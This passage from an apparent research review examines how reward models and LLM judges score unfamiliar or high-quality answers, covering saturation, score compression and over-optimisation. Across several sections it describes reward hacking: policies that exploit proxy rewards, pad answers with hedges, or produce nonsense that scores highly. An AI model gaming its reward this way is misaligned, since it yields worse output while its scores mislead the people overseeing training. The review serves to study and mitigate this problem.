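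It is less clear why the reward model would prefer predictable text. If it had learned this preference from the training pairs, it should have shared more mistakes with the baseline when predictability was a better guide to quality in those pairs. Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2) between the two.

They also tried four methods that search the language model's internal representations for a concept such as truthfulness, instead of training the whole scorer as usual. None did clearly better than guessing on the Alpaca quality shift.

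The reward model had less trouble judging answers to harder questions than ranking answers of higher quality than those it learned from. When it trained on easy Alpaca instructions and then judged answers to hard ones, it was right about 80% of the time, again assuming an attainable accuracy of 0.9. The same test with programming problems gave about 70%.

The Alpaca result may overstate the problem, because Clymer and colleagues chose this shift as one of 15 diverse ones on which ordinary training generalised poorly. The code and SHP quality shifts were not among the 15, which suggests that the reward model did better on them. The "high-quality" answers were also better than the training answers but not exceptional. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement, so doing well would not show that it can judge superhuman work.

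The test also can't detect saturation, because it shows which answer in each pair scored higher but not whether either scored higher than the training answers. The better answers could all have scored above the training range but in the wrong order, or they could have bunched together below the top of that range.

### Rubrics on stronger and weaker answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored answers with rubrics instead of a trained reward model. For each prompt, the language model GPT-4.1 wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3, without being shown any answers. A smaller model then checked each answer against the list, and the score was the weighted share of the criteria that the answer met.

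They compared the rubrics' choices with those of GPT-4.1 acting as a reference judge. The rubrics agreed with the judge on 40.3% of pairs when both answers came from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and on 66.2% when both came from Qwen3-8B-Base, a weaker version of the same model. Rubrics revised using strong answers did somewhat better on the stronger pairs.

Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so the 40.3% doesn't necessarily mean that the rubrics did worse than guessing. Suppose 10% of the weaker pairs tied. The rubrics would then have ranked 74% of the remaining pairs correctly. The same success rate on the stronger pairs would give 40.3% overall if 45% of them tied, which would mean that the rubrics often couldn't separate strong answers. If no stronger pairs tied, the rubrics would have ranked most of them the wrong way round. The two percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish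 these cases.

Ties probably explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues note that an excellent answer and a merely great one can easily tie under a rubric. They tie at the maximum score if both meet every criterion, and below it if each meets only some criteria but the total weights are the same. The instructions for writing the rubrics suggested that an answer should fail about half the criteria, so many of the ties may have been well below the maximum.

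The stronger pairs may also have been harder to rank by any method. If two answers from Qwen3-8B tend to be closer in quality than two from the weaker model, the rubrics are less able to separate them and the judge's own choice is less reliable. A fairer comparison would match pairs by how much their answers differ in quality.

This experiment varies the quality of the answers, but it doesn't clearly go beyond a training range. The rubrics had no training examples of their own, and GPT-4.1 could probably have written answers as good as those from Qwen3-8B. The result still matters for training, because Zhang and colleagues argue that mistakes in ranking the best answers do the most damage to a policy.

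### Tests that change the form of the answers

Other studies of reward models under distribution shift don't test them on better answers than those they learned from. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small model learns from a dataset's original labels and then labels new pairs for a larger model. "Strong" refers to the larger model, not to the answers it scores, so despite the name this isn't a test of extrapolation to better answers.

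The study used six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. It tested each reward model on new pairs from its own dataset and on the other two datasets of the same kind. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on labels from a 1-billion-parameter model ranked 75.7% of pairs correctly on its own dataset, HelpSteer3, but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful.

The weak labels explained only part of the drop in accuracy. Even with HelpSteer3's original labels, the larger model ranked only 61.0% of the Anthropic Helpful pairs correctly, compared with 72.6% when it trained on Anthropic Helpful itself. Averaged over all the transfers between datasets, changing the dataset lowered accuracy by 5.22 percentage points and the weak labels lowered it by another 1.15. Le and colleagues reduced the loss from weak labels to 0.23 points by penalising the larger model when its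 internal representations moved too far from their starting point, but the loss from changing the dataset remained.

The datasets differ in their prompts, writing style and annotation rules. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3, for example, and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues caution that they can't separate the effects of these differences. Some of the lost accuracy may come from annotators following different rules about which answer is better, rather than from reward model mistakes. The average quality of the answers may differ too, but the researchers did not control it or hold out the best answers, so the study can't show how well reward models rank answers above the training range.

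LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed the form of the text more cleanly in an earlier study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a reward model on English summaries, then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% in English to 70.3% with only the prompts translated, 65.7% with only the summaries translated, and 64.4% with both. As with paraphrases, the drop reflects unfamiliar form rather than extreme quality.

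LeVine and colleagues also damaged the text by inserting, deleting and replacing random words. They compared the reward model's accuracy with its confidence, which is the probability the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring response. When they damaged the summaries slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When the damage was heavy, confidence fell too, and it matched accuracy better than it had on ordinary summaries.

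Lower confidence means a smaller gap between the two scores, as the reversion hypothesis predicts. But a perfect scorer would behave much the same way, since two summaries scrambled into nonsense are about equally bad. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for reversion, and it tests worse answers instead of better ones.

The same researchers tried to detect responses unlike the training data by their low scores alone. The method was only moderately good at telling pairs with translated summaries from pairs in English, achieving 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It would also be poor at finding outstanding answers, because a response with a record high score would count as the most similar to the training data.

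### The missing experiment

Brown and colleagues trained reward models for robots and games without the best examples, then plotted the models' scores for those examples against their true quality. The main missing experiment is the same test for language, which no published study appears to have run. Clymer and colleagues came closest, but they looked at the order of answers within pairs, which can't show where scores start to level off. Showing that would require putting the training answers and the better answers on the same plot.

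The main obstacle is that many prompts have no measure of answer quality as reliable as a simulator's record of how far a robot has run. Reward model scores can't serve as that measure. For the reward models in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), correct solutions scored higher than wrong ones on average, but wrong solutions could still dominate the highest scores.

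Testing on programs with a known number of bugs would avoid much of this difficulty. Researchers could train a reward model only on programs with at least four bugs, then check whether its scores keep rising as the number falls from four to zero. This would show whether a language reward model can extrapolate at all along a known scale of quality, although even a clear success would apply only to code, and a program without bugs isn't necessarily exceptional.

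## When do reward models score unfamiliar answers too high?

In many experiments, a policy trained against a reward model keeps earning higher scores while the true quality of its answers peaks and then falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or reward hacking. It happens because the policy finds answers that the reward model scores too high. If reward models simply levelled off on unfamiliar answers, the policy's scores would soon stop rising.

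### Rising scores and falling quality

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this *gold* model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller *proxy* models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

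They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from their starting values. If d is the square root of this divergence, the average gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at 0, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, as did proxies trained on more comparisons.

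The proxy scores kept rising, and at high divergence they seemed to grow roughly in proportion to it. This counts against a simple plateau, but only for answers that the optimisation had selected for high proxy scores. The experiment also doesn't isolate answers better than those in training, because the training answers came from the policy itself and the curves show averages.

Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy score equal to the gold score plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed. If the noise and the gold score have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, there must be errors of another kind, such as large overestimates concentrated on bad answers.

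### What later studies changed

The rise and fall also occurs with rubric rewards, as *Rubric Dropout* found, and with LLM judges, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found. In the latter, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using a judge to choose the better of two drafts. One judge had 4 billion parameters and reasoned before giving its verdict. The policy trained with it reached an Elo rating (a score computed from pairwise contests) of 803 according to a larger gold judge, then dropped to 501.

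Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that answered directly, but training with the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge in seven of eight matched comparisons. Accuracy on familiar pairs therefore poorly predicted usefulness in training. However, the gold judge may have favoured the direct judges because it also answered directly and came from the same model family. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge, it preferred the stories from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

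Optimizing for an imperfect proxy doesn't always lower true quality. For example, a constant error in the proxy is harmless (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that under best-of-N, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of samples grows, so it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Drawing more samples always helps if answers with higher proxy scores are better on average all the way to the top, but it eventually hurts if the very highest scores go to bad answers.

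Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this formula, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the peak gain by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the policy's KL divergence grow with log M and no faster.

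Their theory assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other answer's. This rules out extrapolation, because comparisons then provide no information about answers they don't include. The formula fits the experiments closely, but that doesn't show that the assumption is true, because a slow gain from extra data could have other causes.

### Extrapolation error

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term *extrapolation error* for wrongly high rewards on outputs outside the training data. The term comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this error is a main cause of over-optimisation.

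The reward model had a second output layer for detecting unfamiliar responses. This layer learned to predict the next token in the answers the reward model was trained on. A token is *unsupported* if the layer gives it a probability of practically zero, and a response is unsupported if it contains at least one such token. The policy wrote more and more unsupported responses as its training went on.

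Dai and colleagues then paired the policy's responses with the original model's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same response in each pair. Over three training runs, the two models agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs with supported responses, but on only 58% to 62% of pairs with unsupported ones.

A flat or noisy score would also lower agreement, so lower agreement doesn't prove overestimation. The better evidence is that the proxy reward rose during ordinary training while the gold reward fell. Unsupported responses were more common late in training, when the policy had changed in other ways, so unfamiliar tokens may not account for the whole gap. The test concerns unfamiliar wording, so it doesn't show what happens to answers of higher quality than those in training.

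Their remedy changes the estimates of future reward that guide the policy's training. It gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. With proxies of three sizes, the gold reward kept rising under this method, whereas most of the five comparison methods over-optimised. In another test, GPT-4o replaced the gold reward model as the judge. After 158 training steps, the new method's policy beat the original model in 62% of comparisons, versus 47% for a policy trained in the ordinary way.

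The method treats a real improvement and a trick the same way if both use unsupported tokens. For example, a mathematical proof could get the lowest value even if the step that made it better was unlike anything in the training answers. Dai and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy among those that use only supported tokens.

More data of the same kind may not solve the problem either. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the reward model learns from the original policy's answers and the policy then changes. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, larger reward models handled unfamiliar responses better. Prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often destabilized training or made it collapse, so the developers used only prompts from the reward model's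 training data. They also left out mathematics, because including it lowered results on a competition benchmark by 2%.

### Different scores for equally good answers

Reward models can also give very different scores to answers of the same quality. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this *oversensitivity*. One of their prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several correct answers because the tournament includes doubles. A reward model called Skywork V1 gave these scores:

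| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

The answers "Djokovic" and "Farah" are equally correct, but "Djokovic" scored 18 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means odds of about 66 million to one that a person would prefer the answer "Djokovic". "Farah" also scored below "Sock", although Sock did not win.

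Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on prompts with several correct answers. They measured *discriminative ability*, which is how often a better answer gets a clearly higher score, and *specificity*, which is how often equally good answers get nearly equal scores. They counted two scores as nearly equal if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. Discriminative ability was between 93% and 99%, but specificity was only 35% to 45%. Standard accuracy tests don't reveal this weakness because they usually treat one answer as better than the others.

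A policy can learn to exploit these differences. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences, 80% of which favored following instructions and 20% of which favored hedging words such as "possibly". The policy first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges.

To fix this, they group answers whose scores are hard to tell apart and give each group a whole-number reward. To judge whether two scores really differ, they run the reward model several times with a few of its internal units randomly switched off and measure how much the scores vary. Grouping raised specificity for all four models but somewhat reduced discriminative ability. In 24 comparisons of policies trained with and without grouping, it clearly improved the results in 10 and made no clear difference in the rest.

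None of these answers was better than the training data, but the finding also affects how to interpret scores on better answers. A reward model could give ten outstanding proofs widely spread scores because their notation or length differs, even if it can't distinguish the most insightful one. A wide spread among the top scores therefore doesn't rule out saturation.

Grouping could make reward models even less sensitive to real improvements, because if an improvement raises the score only slightly, grouping may remove that increase along with the noise. The theory behind the method assumes that each prompt has a class of best possible answers. This assumption is reasonable for a question like who won Wimbledon, but less so for a research problem. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the method could slow learning and lower a model's peak ability.

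### Bounding the reward on purpose

Because very high scores are often wrong, some developers make the reward saturate deliberately. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then flattens. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), leaves the reward model alone and transforms its score before the policy trains on it:

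training reward = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the score of the policy's answer and r_ref is the score of a reference answer that the model wrote before reinforcement learning began. The result is the Bradley–Terry probability that the policy's answer is preferable to the reference. It starts near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, and can't exceed 1. By default the method averages this probability over ten reference answers, though using one worked about as well.

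Bounding the reward also helps the *critic*, a second model that many training algorithms use to predict future rewards. Very large rewards make its predictions unstable, which makes changes to the policy erratic.

The main experiment compared several ways of preventing over-optimisation when training Gemma2-2B, a small open language model. The table shows how often each resulting policy beat the model it started from on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, and the figures adjust for their length.

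| Method | Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 0.1% |
| Clip | Cuts off scores more than one standard deviation from the running average | 0.0% |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Minmax | Rescales scores between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | Applies a sigmoid to the difference from a reference | 70.8% |

Ordinary training ruined the policy, which answered one request for presentation slides about computer chips with technical-sounding nonsense that began "In enchanting architectural mosaics". Clipping also limits the reward but failed completely, possibly because its upper limit rises with the running average. When Fu and colleagues trained for twice as long, WARM and Minmax began to over-optimise too, while PAR kept its win rate.

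The reward model's preference probability tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8 and less well above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference, so the scores became less reliable well before the sigmoid flattened.

The benefit varied between models and training algorithms. Qwen3-4B showed no lasting over-optimisation with or without PAR. Under GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, the unbounded reward finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues note that PAR mainly prevents the model from getting worse after its best point in training, and does little to raise the win rate at that point.

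The drawback of a bounded reward is that it gives almost no credit for a real advance. Under PAR, the first 3 points above the reference raise the training reward by 0.45, the next 3 by 0.045 and the next 3 by 0.002. If the reward model scored a brilliant answer 9 points above the reference, training would barely favour it over an excellent one at 6. GRPO could recover some of the difference because it compares answers in groups and divides by the spread of their rewards. But if the group also contained an ordinary answer, the excellent and brilliant ones would still get nearly the same credit.

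Developers could keep the reward sensitive by replacing the reference with stronger answers as the policy improves. This would help only if the reward model still scored better answers above good ones.

### How a flat scorer can produce record scores

Saturation and over-optimisation can occur in the same reward model. Suppose a reward model is accurate up to a quality of 8 and gives every better answer a score of 8 on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If a policy writes many answers of quality 12 and a developer keeps the one with the highest score, the expected score of that answer is 9.5 with 10 answers, 10.5 with 100 and 11.2 with 1,000. The highest score keeps rising even though the reward model is saturated and the chosen answer is no better than the others.

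Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Good average accuracy does not prevent it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on its own data, but none of the gain it predicts from the best option is real, because the optimisation moves to a region where data is sparse and the model is badly wrong.

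True quality falls if some bad answers have especially variable scores. Suppose one answer in 100 is strange, with a quality of 3 and a score that averages 3 with a standard deviation of 4. Among 1,000 answers, the best strange one scores about 9.2 and the best ordinary one about 11.2, so the developer usually picks an ordinary answer. Among 10,000 answers, the best strange one scores about 13.0 and the best ordinary one about 11.8, so the developer picks a strange answer about three times in four. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this effect, because it makes the strange answers more common once they have been found.

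This fits the finding by Kang, Setlur and colleagues that predictions on unfamiliar inputs usually revert to a constant, with a few exceptions. An unfamiliar answer that wasn't written to get a high score is probably not one of the exceptions, but rewarding a policy for high scores pushes it towards them.

Over-optimisation experiments are therefore weak evidence of how a reward model would score an exceptional answer from a human expert who was not trying to raise the score. The model might score that answer no higher than an ordinary good one, even if its highest scores keep rising during optimisation. If the model underrated real advances and overrated nonsense during training, the policy would learn to produce nonsense.

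## Do LLM judges run out of scale on strong work?

An LLM judge that grades out of 10 can't go above 10, whereas a reward model's format sets no maximum. The judge may give a 10 because the work is excellent or because it missed a mistake, and the score looks the same either way. In translation and mathematics, several judges gave high marks freely, many of them to flawed work. On a clinical drawing test, judges gave the top mark too rarely. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the top of a familiar range. Only the mathematics involves work that the judges usually could not produce themselves.

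### Top marks for translations

Machine translation provides the most detailed measurements. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared pointwise and joint scoring, using the language models Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as judges. In pointwise scoring, the judge graded each translation on its own. In joint scoring, it read two to four translations of the same sentence, compared them in writing, ranked them and then scored each one.

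The table gives the saturation rate across seven datasets, and the share of pairs that each judge ranked correctly.

| Judge | Scoring | Saturation rate | Correct ranking, average of six test sets | Correct ranking, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pointwise | 28–64% | 56% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Joint | 22–40% | 70% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Pointwise | 19–47% | 52% | 47% |
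| DeepSeek-R1 | Joint | 3–13% | 68% | 82% |
| Random scores | – | – | 40% | 45% |

The hard pairs come from 396 Chinese and English texts full of idioms, slang and specialist terms. Each pair contains an expert human translation and one by a weaker model. To make the comparison harder, Yang and colleagues took four of the weaker model's attempts and kept the one that an automatic metric rated highest. The judge was right if it gave the expert translation the higher score.

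Gemini's 51% accuracy may reflect ties rather than guessing, because a tie counted as an error and the high saturation rates suggest that ties were common. If 40% of the pairs tied, Gemini would have ranked 85% of the others correctly.

The test also assumes that the expert translation is always better. This is reasonable for most pairs, given how weak the other model was. But if the model translated a sentence as well as the expert did, a judge that correctly gave both translations the same score would have lost a point.

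A bad translation can get full marks. For example, a Chinese restaurant notice announces a "seven-five discount", meaning customers pay 75% of the usual price. DeepSeek-R1 graded two translations separately and gave 10 to both the correct one, which offered 25% off, and the wrong one, which offered 75% off. When it graded them together, it gave the wrong one a 1. So the judge could detect the mistake, but missed it when grading the fluent sentence alone. A 20-point scale would not have helped, because the judge would probably have given both translations a 20.

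In another example, the top marks are easier to defend. Gemini gave 10 to each of three acceptable translations of a headline about Afghan women, which differed in whether they referred to the women's political "status", "role" or "clout". When it scored them jointly, it gave them 10, 9 and 8, separating them by small differences in style.

Joint scoring lowers the saturation rate partly by design. In most datasets, each group contained two to four translations, usually four. If the judge gave a 10 to one translation in each group, the saturation rate would be about 29%, which is well within Gemini's range for joint scoring. A 10 may then mean only that a translation was the best in its group. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the best translation in a poor group can get a high score, and that scores from different groups aren't on a common scale. A translation that scored 9 in one group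 might be worse than one that scored 7 in another.

Fewer ties don't explain the whole improvement in ranking. Yang and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry reward model, which scores each translation alone but can output any number, so it should rarely produce ties. It ranked 59% of the hard pairs correctly, while a joint judge trained from the same language model on the same annotated translations ranked 74% correctly. On the other five test sets, which contain more ordinary sentences, the two models averaged about 63% and 62%. Comparing translations side by side seems to help mainly when mistakes are hard to spot.

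None of these tests goes beyond the judges' training range. Yang and colleagues added a human reference translation to about half of the groups in their own judges' training data, so that data already included expert-level work. The training data for Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 probably included many professional translations too.

### A reward that levels off early

Yang and colleagues then trained a translation policy with GRPO, using their trained judges to provide the rewards. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so if every answer in a group gets the maximum, the group provides no signal for improving the policy.

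With a pointwise judge, the reward came close to its maximum early in training. But for translations from English into seven European languages, a separate LLM judge's average grade fell from 66 before training to 8 after it. The policy had begun to answer in English when asked for other languages, and the pointwise judge, which was trained only on Chinese–English examples, did not penalise this. The reward therefore plateaued early partly because the judge gave terrible translations nearly the highest possible score.

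The policy did improve on Chinese-to-English translation, which the judge was trained on. The average grade rose from 85.5 to 89.0 with the pointwise judge and to 89.9 with the joint one.

The joint judge's reward rose more slowly and never settled near the maximum. In the seven other languages, the average grade rose from 66 to 84, so this judge was clearly more useful for training. The shape of its reward curve is weaker evidence, because joint scores depend on the other translations in the group, which makes their average a poor measure of how good the translations have become.

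### Crowding in mathematics and video

Scores also crowd near the top when LLM judges grade research-level mathematics, as with the two Qwen judges in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*. For each problem, the judges graded ten solutions, one by an expert and nine by language models. People had checked all ten, and five were wrong. The Qwen judges were far too generous, giving most solutions scores close to 10.

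Yet the crowded scores distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones nearly as well as the more varied scores of the two GPT-OSS judges. The larger Qwen judge scored a correct solution above a wrong one about 69% of the time, counting a tie as half, compared with 71% for the larger GPT-OSS judge. The gap was somewhat bigger for the highest-scoring solution to each problem, which was correct 61% to 63% of the time with the Qwen judges and 67% to 72% with the GPT-OSS judges.

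The Qwen judges probably did this well because the researchers averaged 64 grades from each judge for every solution. An average of 9.8 differs from one of 9.6 even if most of the individual grades are 10. With only one grade per solution, there would be many more ties.

Models that score AI-generated videos can bunch their scores too. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) had several models grade 240 videos from 1 to 5 and compared the results with human ratings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, gave scores in a narrow high band, with a standard deviation of only 0.20. Giving the model a rubric raised this to 0.28, but two-thirds of the compared pairs still tied.

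To reduce ties, they replaced the written score with a probability-weighted average of the possible scores. With both this average and the rubric, the standard deviation reached 0.47.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.50 without a rubric and 1.16 with one, which was closer to the spread of the human ratings. More spread is not always better, since random errors also spread scores out. Tang and colleagues found that the scores differed from human ratings even with the rubric, and then trained the scorer to match the size of the gaps between people's ratings. The study used ordinary generated videos, so it doesn't test exceptional quality.

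### Judges that avoid the top

Some LLM judges underuse the highest score. Psychologists have long studied *central tendency bias*, the habit of avoiding both ends of a scale, in human raters. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) tested language models for it in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, using the Clock Drawing Test, which screens for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate).

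The researchers selected 597 clock drawings by older Americans, with about 100 at each score from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22% of the drawings that humans had scored 5, and a 4 to 60% of them. It also gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans had scored 0. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern more strongly. Common summary statistics would have hidden the problem, because 92% of GPT-5's scores were within one point of the human score, compared with 91% for an image model trained on clock drawings.

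Errors at the ends of a scale can only move scores toward the middle, so any imperfect rater will show some compression. The comparison with the trained image model is better evidence of a bias, because GPT-5 erred toward the middle on 34% of drawings, compared with 26% for the image model.

Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could recognise extreme drawings but tended not to give them extreme scores. They point out that it did use the top score, giving a 5 to 26 of the 100 drawings that deserved a 4. But drawings worth a 4 were slightly more likely to get a 5 than drawings worth a 5 were. If GPT-5 had only been cautious, it should have given its few 5s to the best drawings, so it seems to have also had trouble telling a 4 from a 5.

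GPT-5 gave the top score to more of the drawings that deserved it, 52%, when the researchers first showed it 30 scored examples, five for each score. The share of the worst drawings that got the lowest score rose less, from 35% to 41%. The researchers also suspected that medical language was making the model cautious, so they rewrote the task as a general judgement of image quality. The scoring got worse, with only 5% of the best drawings getting a 5.

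People made these drawings, and all of them fit within the test's scale, so the study can't show how a judge would score AI output of exceptional quality. It does show that a low saturation rate can be misleading, because a judge that rarely gives top marks, and so seems to have room on its scale for better work, may already be confusing the best work with the second best.

### Changing the scale

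If a judge crowds its scores near the top, a developer could try extending or renumbering the scale, but the choice of numbers can itself affect the grades. Kim and colleagues found that changing only the range altered many of the grades, even after conversion to a common scale.

Fujinuma (2025) isolated this effect in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* by changing only the labels on a five-point scale. The judges graded the coherence of news summaries from 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 or 3 to 7. The table shows the correlation between their scores and human ratings (1 means a perfect match in ranking).

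| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The best range differed between the two judges. Each was also biased towards particular scores. On the scale from 2 to 6, for example, the Llama model gave mostly 4s. Smaller models from the same family often had similar biases, so Fujinuma corrected a larger model by subtracting a share of a smaller model's log-probability for each score. This raised the Qwen judge's average correlation from 0.39 to 0.44. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and larger judges may be less sensitive to labels.

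The rest of the prompt also affects the grades. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o grade 2,780 responses from 1 to 5, then repeated the grading with small changes to the instructions. Listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 24% of the grades, and replacing the numbers with letters changed 18%.

Adding a reference answer labelled as worth a 5 had the largest effect, changing 46% of the grades. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since Li and colleagues note that earlier work found reference answers make judges more accurate, and the clock drawings also suggest that examples help a judge recognise top-quality work. But a reference with the highest possible score defines a 5 as about as good as the reference, so the judge cannot give a much better answer a higher score.

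### When the work deserves top marks

A judge can also have a high saturation rate because the texts deserve top scores. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected more than a million scores from four open models, covering 27 languages and tasks such as translation, summarisation and question answering. Most of the texts were reference answers written by people, which benchmarks treat as correct. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score was above 4.5 for question answering and for human-written reference translations.

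To find out whether the judges or the texts were responsible, the researchers had three of the judges grade AI-generated translations and summaries.

| Measure | Aya 32B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, reference texts | 4.35 | 4.42 | 4.31 |
| Average score, AI outputs | 3.68 | 3.35 | 3.32 |
| Standard deviation, reference texts | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Standard deviation, AI outputs | 1.41 | 1.03 | 1.18 |

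The scores spread out, so the judges were not giving high marks to everything. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the earlier compression came from the design of the test. But the AI outputs also scored lower on average. The judges could evidently tell good texts from poor ones, but the comparison doesn't show whether they could rank two excellent texts.

Whether a judge's scores reach a ceiling can depend on the prompt as well as the quality of the texts. With a simple prompt, a fourth judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave the question-answering references an average of 2.29. When the researchers used different prompts on the same texts, its scores rose into the same range as the other judges'.

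Yang and colleagues found that human graders' scores for randomly chosen translations also often clustered near the maximum. To make their test more demanding, they ensured that each group included the translations with the highest and lowest human scores for that sentence. The quality of the translations is therefore less likely to explain the LLM judges' many top marks. In the mathematics study, half of the solutions were wrong, so their quality can't explain the top marks.

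### Grading work beyond the judge's own ability

A judge can sometimes grade work that it couldn't produce. For example, a reader can find a contradiction in a proof without being able to write a correct one. But a judge that can't solve the problem has no answer of its own to check against, so a polished argument with a hidden gap may look convincing.

The mathematics study tested this by giving each judge model 64 attempts at every problem, then comparing the scores it gave as a judge to correct and wrong solutions. The gap between these scores shrank sharply as the problems became harder for the model, though it stayed above zero on problems the model almost never solved. The judges could therefore grade some work beyond their own ability, but much less reliably.

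The judge's instructions may have contributed to the decline. The judge had to work through the problem first and then compare the solution with its own reasoning. When it can't solve a problem, its reasoning will usually be wrong, and it could mark down a correct solution for disagreeing with that reasoning.

The researchers examined 112 wrong solutions that the larger GPT-OSS judge had scored above average but a second method had scored below average. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need in order to check the solution, 69% contained incorrect reasoning, and 31% based an important claim on a named result without deriving it or stating when it applies. Because the researchers chose cases where the two methods disagreed, these figures may not hold for the judge's mistakes in general.

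The judge was especially unreliable on solutions written by human experts. The larger GPT-OSS judge scored the expert's solution above the average wrong solution on only 49% of the problems, while it scored the average correct solution above the average wrong one on 81%. Two reward models trained for mathematics did far worse. One scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on less than 2% of the problems, and the other never did. However, the researchers had to extend these models to handle longer texts than they were designed for.

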